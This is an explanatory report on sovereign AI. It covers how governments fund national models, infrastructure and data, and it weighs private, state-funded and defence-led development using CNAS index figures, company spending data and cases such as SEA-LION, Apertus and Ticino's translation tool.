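# Sovereign AI strategies: how states fund national AI models, and what private firms and militaries each contribute

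## What sovereign AI means and who can build it

Sovereign AI is a government-backed effort to reduce a country's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure, models or data. Most of these efforts began after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They respond to a market dominated by the United States and China. Those two countries hold 90 percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, and their companies have developed virtually all the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By mid-2026, 67 other countries had at least one sovereign AI project, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

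The term "sovereign AI" builds on older ones. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces "Internet sovereignty" to a Chinese government white paper of 2010 and to the idea that a state should control the data crossing its borders. European governments later took up "digital sovereignty" in a wider sense, which *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes as choice and agency for society as a whole. The move to "sovereign AI" owes much to Nvidia, which designs and sells AI chips. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the term, and cites reports that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent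 of the company's revenue.

There is no agreed definition of sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as a policy of placing the development, deployment and control of AI in domestic hands. Meinhardt and colleagues define it more loosely, as a state's capacity to decide for itself how it develops, uses and governs AI. Singapore's national language models, SEA-LION, fall short of Chavez's definition because Singapore trained them on Amazon Web Services servers, although Chavez's own table of sovereign models includes them. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates "harder" notions, which require an entirely domestic supply, from "softer" ones, under which a government keeps some leverage over its suppliers.

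Lawmakers and officials have not settled what sovereign AI means either. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times without a definition, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told foreign governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI by buying American AI and running it under their own control. Four months later Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called digital sovereignty a trap.

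### Supply, law and language

Governments pursue at least three aims under the one word, and a project can serve one of them while doing little for the others.

Secure supply means that nobody abroad can cut a country off from the AI it uses. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer to comply. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing them. Some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch". The phrase doesn't fully fit the case, because American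 customers lost access too, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the company understood the government's concern to be a way around the model's safeguards. Still, foreign customers lost a service for almost three weeks and had no say in the decision.

Legal authority is a different problem, because a service can run without interruption and still be subject to another country's courts. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored abroad. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that concern about the act is growing even among American allies. Keeping data inside the country does not remove this exposure. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, therefore distinguish data localisation, which concerns only where data are stored, from data sovereignty, which requires control over the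 technology that stores and processes them. American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services with local storage and customer-held encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to fight suspension orders in court and to compensate customers for unlawful disclosure. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that American law still applies.

The European proposal gives public purchasers a scale for grading legal authority. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists its four levels: infrastructure located in the EU; demonstrated independence from outside countries; European ownership, control and staff; and control of the whole supply chain. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, conceded that American firms would find the top levels very hard to reach while the CLOUD Act remains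 in force. But most public demand is at the two lower levels, which remain open to American firms, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

Another aim is to fit the local language and culture. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a language model for traditional Chinese. Asked for the date of National Day, it answered 1 October, which is China's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of such models to make things up; Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse. A domestic developer therefore does not guarantee domestic content. TAIDE, a separate Taiwanese project, serves the cultural aim with a foreign model. Its developers took Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on Taiwanese government and media text.

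Most national strategies also aim for economic growth, and some governments want more influence over international rules. These motives help explain the budgets, but they reveal little about which dependence a project is supposed to remove.

### The layers a state can try to control

Specialists describe AI as a "stack" of layers, each of which depends on those below it. The layers usually listed are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds data as a sixth. Four layers matter most for sovereign AI.

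Dependence on foreign suppliers is hardest to escape in compute, meaning chips and data centres. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer ran late because of US export controls on Nvidia chips. Stanford HAI points out that "compute sovereignty" can mean that a data centre stands on national soil, belongs to a national firm, or contains national chips. A Danish foundation and the Danish state paid for the Gefion supercomputer in Copenhagen, but it runs on 1,528 Nvidia processors.

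Most governments' initial advantage is in data, because they hold archives, records and broadcasts that foreign developers may lack. Sweden's GPT-SW3 models, for example, were trained partly on a free online collection of the country's literature. Yet only one in five of the governments that CNAS tracks has a project with an explicit data component.

Models are the next layer, and applications, the services people use, are the top layer. Applications are the cheapest layer to buy and the easiest to mistake for national capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes government contracts for off-the-shelf AI services, even ones the vendor has tuned for a particular use, if the purchase adds nothing to the country's own AI capability.

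Few governments try to own all of this. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, but Tanner and colleagues conclude that it is structurally infeasible for almost any country. The layers also interact. Singh and Sengupta express a country's control over its models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where x is direct spending on models, a measures how productive that spending is, D and C are domestic capacity in data and compute on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is the strength with which data and compute reinforce each other. Since D and C multiply, a country that scores 0.5 on both gains 0.25θ, while one with 0.9 in compute and 0.1 in data gains only 0.09θ. That is a fair warning against buying chips and neglecting everything else. The formula is an assumption, though, with no estimate behind it, and it has an odd implication: enough spending on models alone brings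 M as close to 1 as one likes, with no domestic data or compute at all.

### Training, adapting and releasing a model

To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. The developer then adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text until the network predicts text well. This gives the developer the most control over what goes into the model, but it is expensive. Singapore's first SEA-LION models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 980 billion tokens (a token is roughly a word). About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in CNAS's data have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

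The alternative is to adapt a base model that somebody else has trained. Developers can feed it more raw text in the target language (continued pretraining), show it examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or reward better answers over worse ones (reinforcement learning). Singapore built its second SEA-LION release on Llama and its third on Google's Gemma, and the project has since used Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Adaptation is far cheaper than training from scratch, and TAIDE's whole budget was $7.4 million. But the adapted model inherits whatever the original developer put into the base. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China up to January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing model and 4 did both.

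Adaptation is possible because some developers release open weights, meaning they publish the learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Of the same 50 projects, 43 have released open weights or promised to. The usual reasons for a government to give away a model it paid for are that free models spread a language more widely and win influence abroad. Open weights give the receiving country real but limited security. An export order cannot switch off a copy that already runs on a ministry's own machines, but the supplier can still keep the next version closed. Meta has said that its newer Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

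### The builders and the state's instruments

Five kinds of organisation might build a national model. Start-ups such as Mistral in France and Sarvam in India specialise in models and depend on outside capital. Large technology platforms such as Google, Meta and Alibaba can fund models with income from their other businesses and run them in their own data centres. State-owned enterprises answer to the government that owns them. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, for example, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Public laboratories, including national academies, universities and supercomputing centres, work mainly with public money. Defence agencies are the least visible of the five. Chavez found in 2024 that very few governments building AI infrastructure publicly mentioned military or intelligence purposes, though he thought such purposes were probably in the background. By 2026 CNAS's data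 included a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform.

Real projects mix these types. A university and a technology company in Abu Dhabi built K2-Think, which the United Arab Emirates released in September 2025, on top of Alibaba's Qwen. In China, private firms lead model development, with state funding and under state rules.

A government that wants to influence any of these builders has five main instruments:

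- **Grant:** the state pays for a project directly, as Singapore did with about $52 million for SEA-LION.
- **Compute allocation:** the state gives developers time on machines that it owns or rents; an Italian-language model, Modello Italia, came out of the publicly funded Leonardo supercomputer.
- **Equity:** the state buys shares, as the US government did when it took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.
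- **Procurement:** the state buys AI services and attaches conditions, such as the European proposal's four levels.
- **Regulation:** the state sets rules for firms that it may neither fund nor own; Chinese law, for instance, requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values.

CNAS leaves pure regulation out of its index, since a rule alone builds nothing. That makes sense for counting projects but would be a poor way to judge state power, because regulation is the only instrument on the list that affects developers who don't want the state's money or business.

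### From defence money to commercial money

States are now trying to influence a technology that companies already lead, which reverses an older arrangement. The US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In the 1960s the agency funded much of the early American work on interactive computing and artificial intelligence, largely at universities such as MIT and Stanford. It also paid for ARPANET, which grew into the internet. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983, spent about a billion dollars over a decade on machine vision, speech recognition and autonomous vehicles. The program fell well short of the machine intelligence it had promised.

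By the 2010s, private companies were funding the leading AI work. Search, advertising and online shopping had given a few of them large data centres and datasets, and the revenue to hire many researchers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI built ChatGPT largely with private investment. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that American firms have since developed over 70 percent of foundation models (large general-purpose models).

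Governments are still involved in computing. By Chavez's count, they owned or backed eight of the top ten supercomputers on the Top500 list in November 2024. However, the list covers only machines whose owners submit results, so it is a weak measure of companies' computing power. Singh and Sengupta take ARPANET as a precedent, arguing that AI may outgrow the control of any one state as that state-funded network did. The comparison is imperfect because the strongest AI models began in private hands and governments are trying to gain control late.

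There are three views on who should lead. The first is that private firms should develop the models, while the state buys them and sets the rules. The second is that the civilian state should pay for national models because the market will not supply secure access or adequate service in smaller languages. The third is that the programme should be run by defence and security agencies, which have funded computing before and have the strongest need for systems that no foreign government can switch off.

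The choice depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether China's private developers are independent of the state. If they are not, their success is weak evidence for leaving the work to firms. The second is what public money has bought in other countries, beyond announcements. The third is how far armed forces already depend on commercial models. Heavy dependence would make a separate military programme harder to build, and perhaps more tempting. The fourth is whether a state can oversee developers it does not own. If it can, the case for owning them is much weaker.

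## The case for leaving model development to private firms

American officials have made the fullest case for leaving AI models to companies. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the administration set out to create "the conditions where private sector-led innovation can flourish". In an executive order that December, President Trump declared that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that covered seven policy areas and would override certain state laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The White House also wanted Congress to open federal datasets to developers and limit their legal liability, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September 2026 the president and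 leading technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Some founders and economists hold similar views. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in November 2025 that "governments should not pick winners or losers", as ITPro reported. In China the economist Zhang Weiying, speaking about industry in general, argued in a well-known 2016 debate that industrial policy fails because officials cannot foresee which technologies will succeed and have poor incentives to choose well. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek is only one company, and an unusually well-funded one, but its case suggests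 that a state grant is not always what a developer lacks.

### Why firms might do it better

The first argument for private development is that firms can fund models without asking a legislature. A profitable company can pay for them with cash from its business. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in cash in its latest fiscal year, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Start-ups have no such income, but they can sell shares to investors who will accept a high chance of losing everything.

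Private firms can also outbid governments for staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles commanded such sums. By comparison, the salary cap for most white-collar US federal staff that year was $195,200. Michael Depp, who helped annotate the Action Plan for CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), expects that the private sector "will usually outcompete the government for top talent". This problem is hard to solve for a state that wants its own frontier model. The argument is weaker for society as a whole, since much of the money is spent on moving the same few people between companies.

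Firms can also abandon a mistake quickly, which matters when nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* recounts how Microsoft slowed its data-centre construction in late 2024, gave up gigawatts of leases and told investors that spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. A ministry that did the same would probably face a public inquiry. But firms can be slow too. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its own data-centre construction noticeably. Dropping a project also harms its users, as governments that built on Meta's Llama may find now that Meta keeps its newer model closed.

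Finally, a firm can spread the cost of training a model across many users. That cost is the same whether one ministry or a hundred million people use the model, although the cost of running it rises with use. Google's cloud business took in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had $460 billion of contracts still to fulfil, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. A national model that serves one country's offices and schools has far fewer users to cover its training cost.

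Supporters of this view still want substantial help from the state, starting with energy. Janet Egan of CNAS cites an estimate by Anthropic that developing a single frontier model will take 5 gigawatts of power in 2028, and that the American AI sector will need at least 50. The Action Plan would open federal land to data centres and power stations and shorten environmental reviews. Supporters also want the state to fund basic research because, as Egan's colleague Ruby Scanlon puts it, public investment "fills what private capital avoids". Finally, they want the state to be a large customer, and the plan would give frontier models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them.

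The state's commitment to its research role looks doubtful. Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, objected that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation even though its own plan assigned the agency much of the research. If the state is responsible for basic research, cutting it weakens the case for leaving the rest of the work to firms.

### Corporate and public spending compared

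Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other capital equipment in 2025, according to a Financial Times count cited by Tom's Hardware. Platformonomics, which includes equipment acquired through finance leases, puts the total at $416 billion. The companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from more than $630 billion in February, according to Fortune (2026), to $725 billion after first-quarter results and as much as $740 billion by the end of October. The table combines Platformonomics' figures for 2025 with the October plans that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

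| Company | Capital spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Plans for 2026, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 118 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | up to 205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | up to 145 |
| Total | 416 | up to 740 |

Public budgets for AI models are much smaller than these sums. Singapore gave SEA-LION about $52 million, and the British government has set aside up to £500 million, roughly $660 million, for its Sovereign AI Unit. In 2025 the four companies spent, on average, Singapore's sum every 67 minutes and Britain's every 14 hours.

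However, those ratios exaggerate the gap in spending on models. About $38 billion of Amazon's total went to the rest of the company, mainly its retail business. Google divides its data centres among search, YouTube, cloud customers and AI, and does not disclose the split. Even the AI share covers running models for customers as well as training new ones. Some of the growth reflects higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its 2026 budget to more expensive memory chips and components. Capital spending also excludes salaries, a large cost for any model developer. When a developer such as OpenAI rents computers, the owner of those computers records the capital spending.

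These corrections make the gap much smaller but don't close it. If only 1 percent of the four companies' 2025 spending went into training models, that would still be about $4 billion in one year, or six times the whole British fund. A government with a budget the size of the British fund cannot expect to match frontier models by training its own from scratch.

The capital argument is strong against a state that wants to compete with Google, but most governments are not attempting that. It is fairly weak against a state that wants a decent model in its own language. SEA-LION's developers, for example, could adapt open models without paying for the original training, so their money went much further than the ratio implies.

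### Investors' patience

Private funding lasts only as long as investors expect a return. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, spent more on capital than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the exception among the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez examined. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about this spending and partly because Intel issued a poor forecast. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned that heavy borrowing by large technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

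Optimists reply that the customers are real. Brent Thill, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, said in the spring that recent revenue growth justified the spending and called the pessimists' thesis "garbage". The evidence for this is better for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can rent out their data centres through large cloud businesses, than for Meta, which could not do so when Platformonomics asked how it would earn a return on so much computing power.

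David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote in November 2025 that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the industry, agrees that Google could step in if OpenAI failed. Having several developers protects well against the failure of one company, but much less well against investors withdrawing from all of them at once, which the companies have made more likely by betting on the same thing. Nvidia also ties the developers' fortunes together, because it both sells them chips and invests in them. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* warns that a retreat from such deals could force cuts across the sector.

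The state might then have to decide whether to rescue them. Sacks's remark came in a post ruling out a federal bailout, a day after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. Friar withdrew the suggestion, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the government to make data centres eligible for manufacturing incentives. Eighteen days after Sacks ruled out a bailout, Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, interpreted a new post by Sacks as groundwork for one.

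The exchange exposed a problem whether or not a bailout followed. The case for private development depends on firms bearing their own losses. If they expect a rescue because AI matters to the contest with China, the public carries part of the risk without owning any of the result. Public funding does not guarantee long-term support either, as the cuts at the National Science Foundation show.

### Concentration

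Leaving models to private firms could also leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone uses. Sacks answered this worry in an August 2025 post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks argued that five American companies were competing at the frontier and kept overtaking one another, so no single company could dictate terms. He thought the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power", which several strong private firms would make harder.

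Sacks drew the same conclusion in June 2026 about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half ownership of AI companies. He warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. In *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*, Nusca (2026) reports that Trump was warmer towards public participation and spoke of making the American public "a partner with the companies". So even the administration most committed to private development has not ruled out giving the public a share of the profits.

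The reply about competition has two weaknesses. First, Sacks inferred from the models of 2025 that AI would not improve itself fast enough for one developer to leave the others behind, but he conceded that this could change and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. The presence of five close rivals in 2025 does not rule out either outcome. Second, developers can compete on models even if a few companies control most of the compute. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS fears a division into compute "haves" and "have nots", with those companies as gatekeepers. A start-up may have a dozen models to choose from and still have to rent its machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

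Sacks's argument also works much better against state ownership than against regulation. Antitrust law can preserve competition between private firms, and safety rules do not require a government to own anything. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and vehicles. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

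China further complicates the case for light regulation. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American systems on several benchmarks. Sacks called this "concerning" and used it to argue against regulating American developers, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Moonshot works under Chinese content rules that no American developer faces at home. Its success shows that a company can lead on a benchmark despite strict rules, which weakens the claim that regulation makes developers fall behind.

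### Small languages and countries without a leading developer

A firm that spreads its costs over many customers has most reason to build what many customers want. Serving speakers of a small language, or a court service with unusual records, may not be worth the effort. Firms sometimes do it anyway, as when OpenAI worked with Iceland in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. However, about 40 Icelandic volunteers helped train the model, and OpenAI kept control of it.

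Defenders of private development can point to open-weight models, which Sacks estimates offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. A government can pay to adapt these models to its own language, as many government-backed projects already do. For public services, the state can act as a customer and specify what it needs. According to The Decoder (2025), Altman has gone further and suggested that governments own AI infrastructure while the market decides which companies succeed.

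These replies are less convincing on secure supply. Leaving models to private firms means relying on domestic companies in the United States, but in Denmark or Singapore it mostly means relying on foreign ones, however efficient they are. The Action Plan treats this as an advantage for the United States and aims to have allies build on American technology. Chilukuri warned in July 2025 that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers, and that the US government's use of economic leverage in trade was making them more so. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users came eleven months later.

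## The case for state-funded national models

For most countries, leaving AI to private firms means depending on foreign ones. Supporters of state funding give five reasons to avoid this: protection against being cut off, legal control over sensitive data, service in languages the market neglects, domestic skills, and public accountability. Governments tend to cite several of these together, but only some of them justify paying to train a model. The others justify only a computer that the state controls.

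### Insurance against being cut off

Governments wanted this insurance before they had a clear example of the danger. Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, said his government was working to boost "the technological independence of Spain and Europe". CNAS links the statement to a Spanish project from October 2025.

One example is the American order of June 2026, which banned foreign access to Anthropic models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Canada's government had gained access only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). The letter containing the order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave no specific details of the security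 concern. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the decision a "massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with American developers, so Gomez had a commercial reason to think so, but *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) used the same phrase about Europe.

The value of the insurance depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, losing an American model does little harm, because a ministry can switch to an open one. A large gap makes the loss more serious, but a national model that trails the frontier replaces only part of what was lost. The insurance therefore works best for routine services. A tax office that uses a foreign model to sort letters could carry on with a weaker domestic one, but a cyber-defence team that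 lost Mythos probably could not, since attackers might still have something as good.

### Data, languages, skills and accountability

A state can keep legal control of its data without building a national model. Mistrust of American data rules is pushing governments towards sovereign clouds, domestic compute and open-source models, according to Chatham House. A court that runs a downloaded model on its own machines keeps its files away from foreign companies, whoever trained the model. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, has a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" whose promoters promise that sensitive government data "does not leave the emirate". But CNAS lists the American company Oracle as the operator, so the data is within reach of the CLOUD Act.

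Language is a better reason to pay for training, because a developer chooses a model's training data. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, was trained on text in some 1,800 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, according to *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* (Herzog, 2025). Critics complained about its mistakes, while experts told Herzog that it needed time. Including a language in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in it.

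Some complaints about foreign models concern politics more than the market's neglect of small languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position. The answer spurred Korean efforts to build domestic models.

One argument for national models is that a country that only buys AI services won't develop the skills to build them. The University of Cape Town, for example, is setting up shared compute with a grant of about $4.2 million so that African researchers can train and adapt models under local control. It aims to have 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year. Such a programme can teach people to build models without producing a national one, and some of the people it trains may leave for companies that pay more.

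Advocates of "public AI" want public institutions to build models for everyone's use and to show how they did it. One such model is Apertus, which EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, helped build. Joshua Tan, who leads work on a service that hosts such models, considers it the best proof that AI can be "a form of public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity". According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights. Outsiders can therefore check what went into the model, which they cannot do when a company publishes only weights.

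Public funding does not guarantee this openness. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites the scholars Jiang and Belli, who warn that projects described as digital sovereignty may often disguise a wish for tighter control. Where the government censors the press, a state-funded model could make citizens less able to hold the government to account.

### What governments have paid for

The CNAS index gives a rough idea of which of these arguments governments act on. A project must pass three tests to enter it, as CNAS explains in its account of the method:

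- **Material support:** the government must commit itself in a document, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and must contribute something of value, such as money, land or computing time. A press release announcing a "strategic partnership" does not count.
- **Sovereign intent:** the project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for national security, the economy or culture.
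- **Substance:** where the budget is public, the state must put in at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

CNAS set the index's minimum funding thresholds low to avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ambition. The index excludes the United States and China, and it counts infrastructure projects only if their computers are located in the country or region. Where a government publishes no budget, the researchers judge the project's scale themselves. They also include announced projects that may never materialise, so the index measures commitments better than results.

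CNAS counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the previous six months. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year. Forty percent of the countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although that total mixes actual spending with announcements. This focus on computing infrastructure addresses concerns about supply and data better than concerns about language.

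Models account for 32 percent of the projects. Most model projects that disclose a base have adapted a foreign one. Three-fifths of the foreign bases are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. But CNAS could identify a base for only 25 of about 63 model projects, so the real American share may be higher or lower. Chinese models, largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries.

About 40 percent of model projects train from scratch, a new high, and CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing foreign suppliers. Its index lists only 21 of the 63 model projects as trained from scratch, which is a third, but the 40 percent figure presumably leaves out projects that don't disclose their method. Most from-scratch models are fairly small, and all lag far behind the frontier.

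### Foreign chips

Training a model domestically still requires chips, which usually come from abroad. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to avoid dependence on American cloud companies only shifts that dependence to another layer of the AI stack.

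That is true, but a country feels the loss of a hosted model sooner than the loss of chip imports. A hosted model can stop working the same evening, as Anthropic's did. Chips already in a data centre keep running after an export ban, and the shortage begins when the country needs replacements or more capacity. The objection is therefore stronger against a plan to train ever larger models than against a plan to keep an existing model in service.

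### Sovereignty as a product

Critics add that chip and cloud companies now sell "sovereignty" to the countries that depend on them. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres that can sometimes be running within 90 days. OpenAI had 18 national initiatives under way. These can adapt its models to local needs, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

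Switching AI suppliers can be hard for a customer. Moving from Nvidia's chips to AMD's or Intel's, for example, requires rewriting much of the customer's software. A supplier can withdraw more easily, as OpenAI did when it chose to shelve Stargate UK, a data-centre project central to Britain's sovereign AI plans.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares these deals with the oil industry. Middle Eastern countries still relied on foreign expertise after they nationalised their oil, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machinery while engineering and research stayed elsewhere. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. Its model-building software is open source, but a licence for production use starts at $4,500 per chip per year. The paper proposes checking whether a deal teaches skills that would be useful with another supplier's tools.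 It notes that the comparison is imperfect, since AI companies come to sell a resource rather than extract one.

The products have some value. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most of the initiatives help keep public data in the country, and many give local developers their first access to advanced chips. In France, the defence group Thales holds a majority of S3NS, a cloud company that uses Google's technology. French ownership and control could shield its customers from American demands for data. This kind of arrangement can improve legal control, but it does much less to secure supply, because S3NS still depends on Google's technology.

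### A weaker model for a bounded task

Even with secure chips, a national model would probably be worse than the best foreign ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* says most states "will never be able to build or sustain frontier AI infrastructure" and presents deploying AI widely as the alternative. Supporters of national models reply that many public tasks don't need a frontier model. Imanol Schlag, a leader of the Swiss project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A news outlet in Basel, for instance, uses a local copy of the Swiss model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for inconsistencies between what politicians said and what they later did.

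The best-documented example comes from Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton in southern Switzerland, which translates many confidential documents. Its staff may use online tools such as DeepL but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. The canton's computer centre has therefore installed a tool based on the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus. Artificialy, a local company, trained this version further for translation, using increasingly selective datasets and finally human translations and feedback. The tool runs in the canton's own data centre, so documents do not leave the building.

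EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the results of Artificialy's benchmark:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8b, before further training | 90 |
| Llama Scout (Meta) | 91.4 |
| Apertus 70b | 92 |
| Apertus 8b, after further training | 94 |

CNAS describes the case as trading capability for domestic control. The canton seems to have given up very little capability on this task, where a model small enough to run on its own machines beat a well-known American one. This is good evidence that a weaker general model can be enough for a narrow task. However, the scores come from the company that built the tool, predate a trial with about 100 employees, and don't include any frontier model.

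The Ticino case is weaker evidence that the canton needed a *Swiss* model. Apertus 8b scored below Llama Scout before the extra training, so the training explains its lead, and similar training might have improved Llama too. Confidentiality did not require Apertus either. Artificialy's earlier tool used Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral's weights can be downloaded, so a local copy would keep documents just as private. Apertus added a public record of its training data. Rudi Belotti of the canton's computer centre said that a public administration should use ethical software, and that this record was an important reason for the switch. Ticino therefore supports the accountability argument better than the confidentiality argument, which people usually cite it for.

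### Adapting open models and spreading purchases

If local hosting and extra training provide most of the benefits of a national model, a government could avoid the expense of training its own base model. It could instead adapt the best open model available, run it on machines it controls, and buy other services from several suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI as one way to keep such choices open. The World Economic Forum also favors managing the risks of dependence over building every layer in *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) similarly concludes from India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

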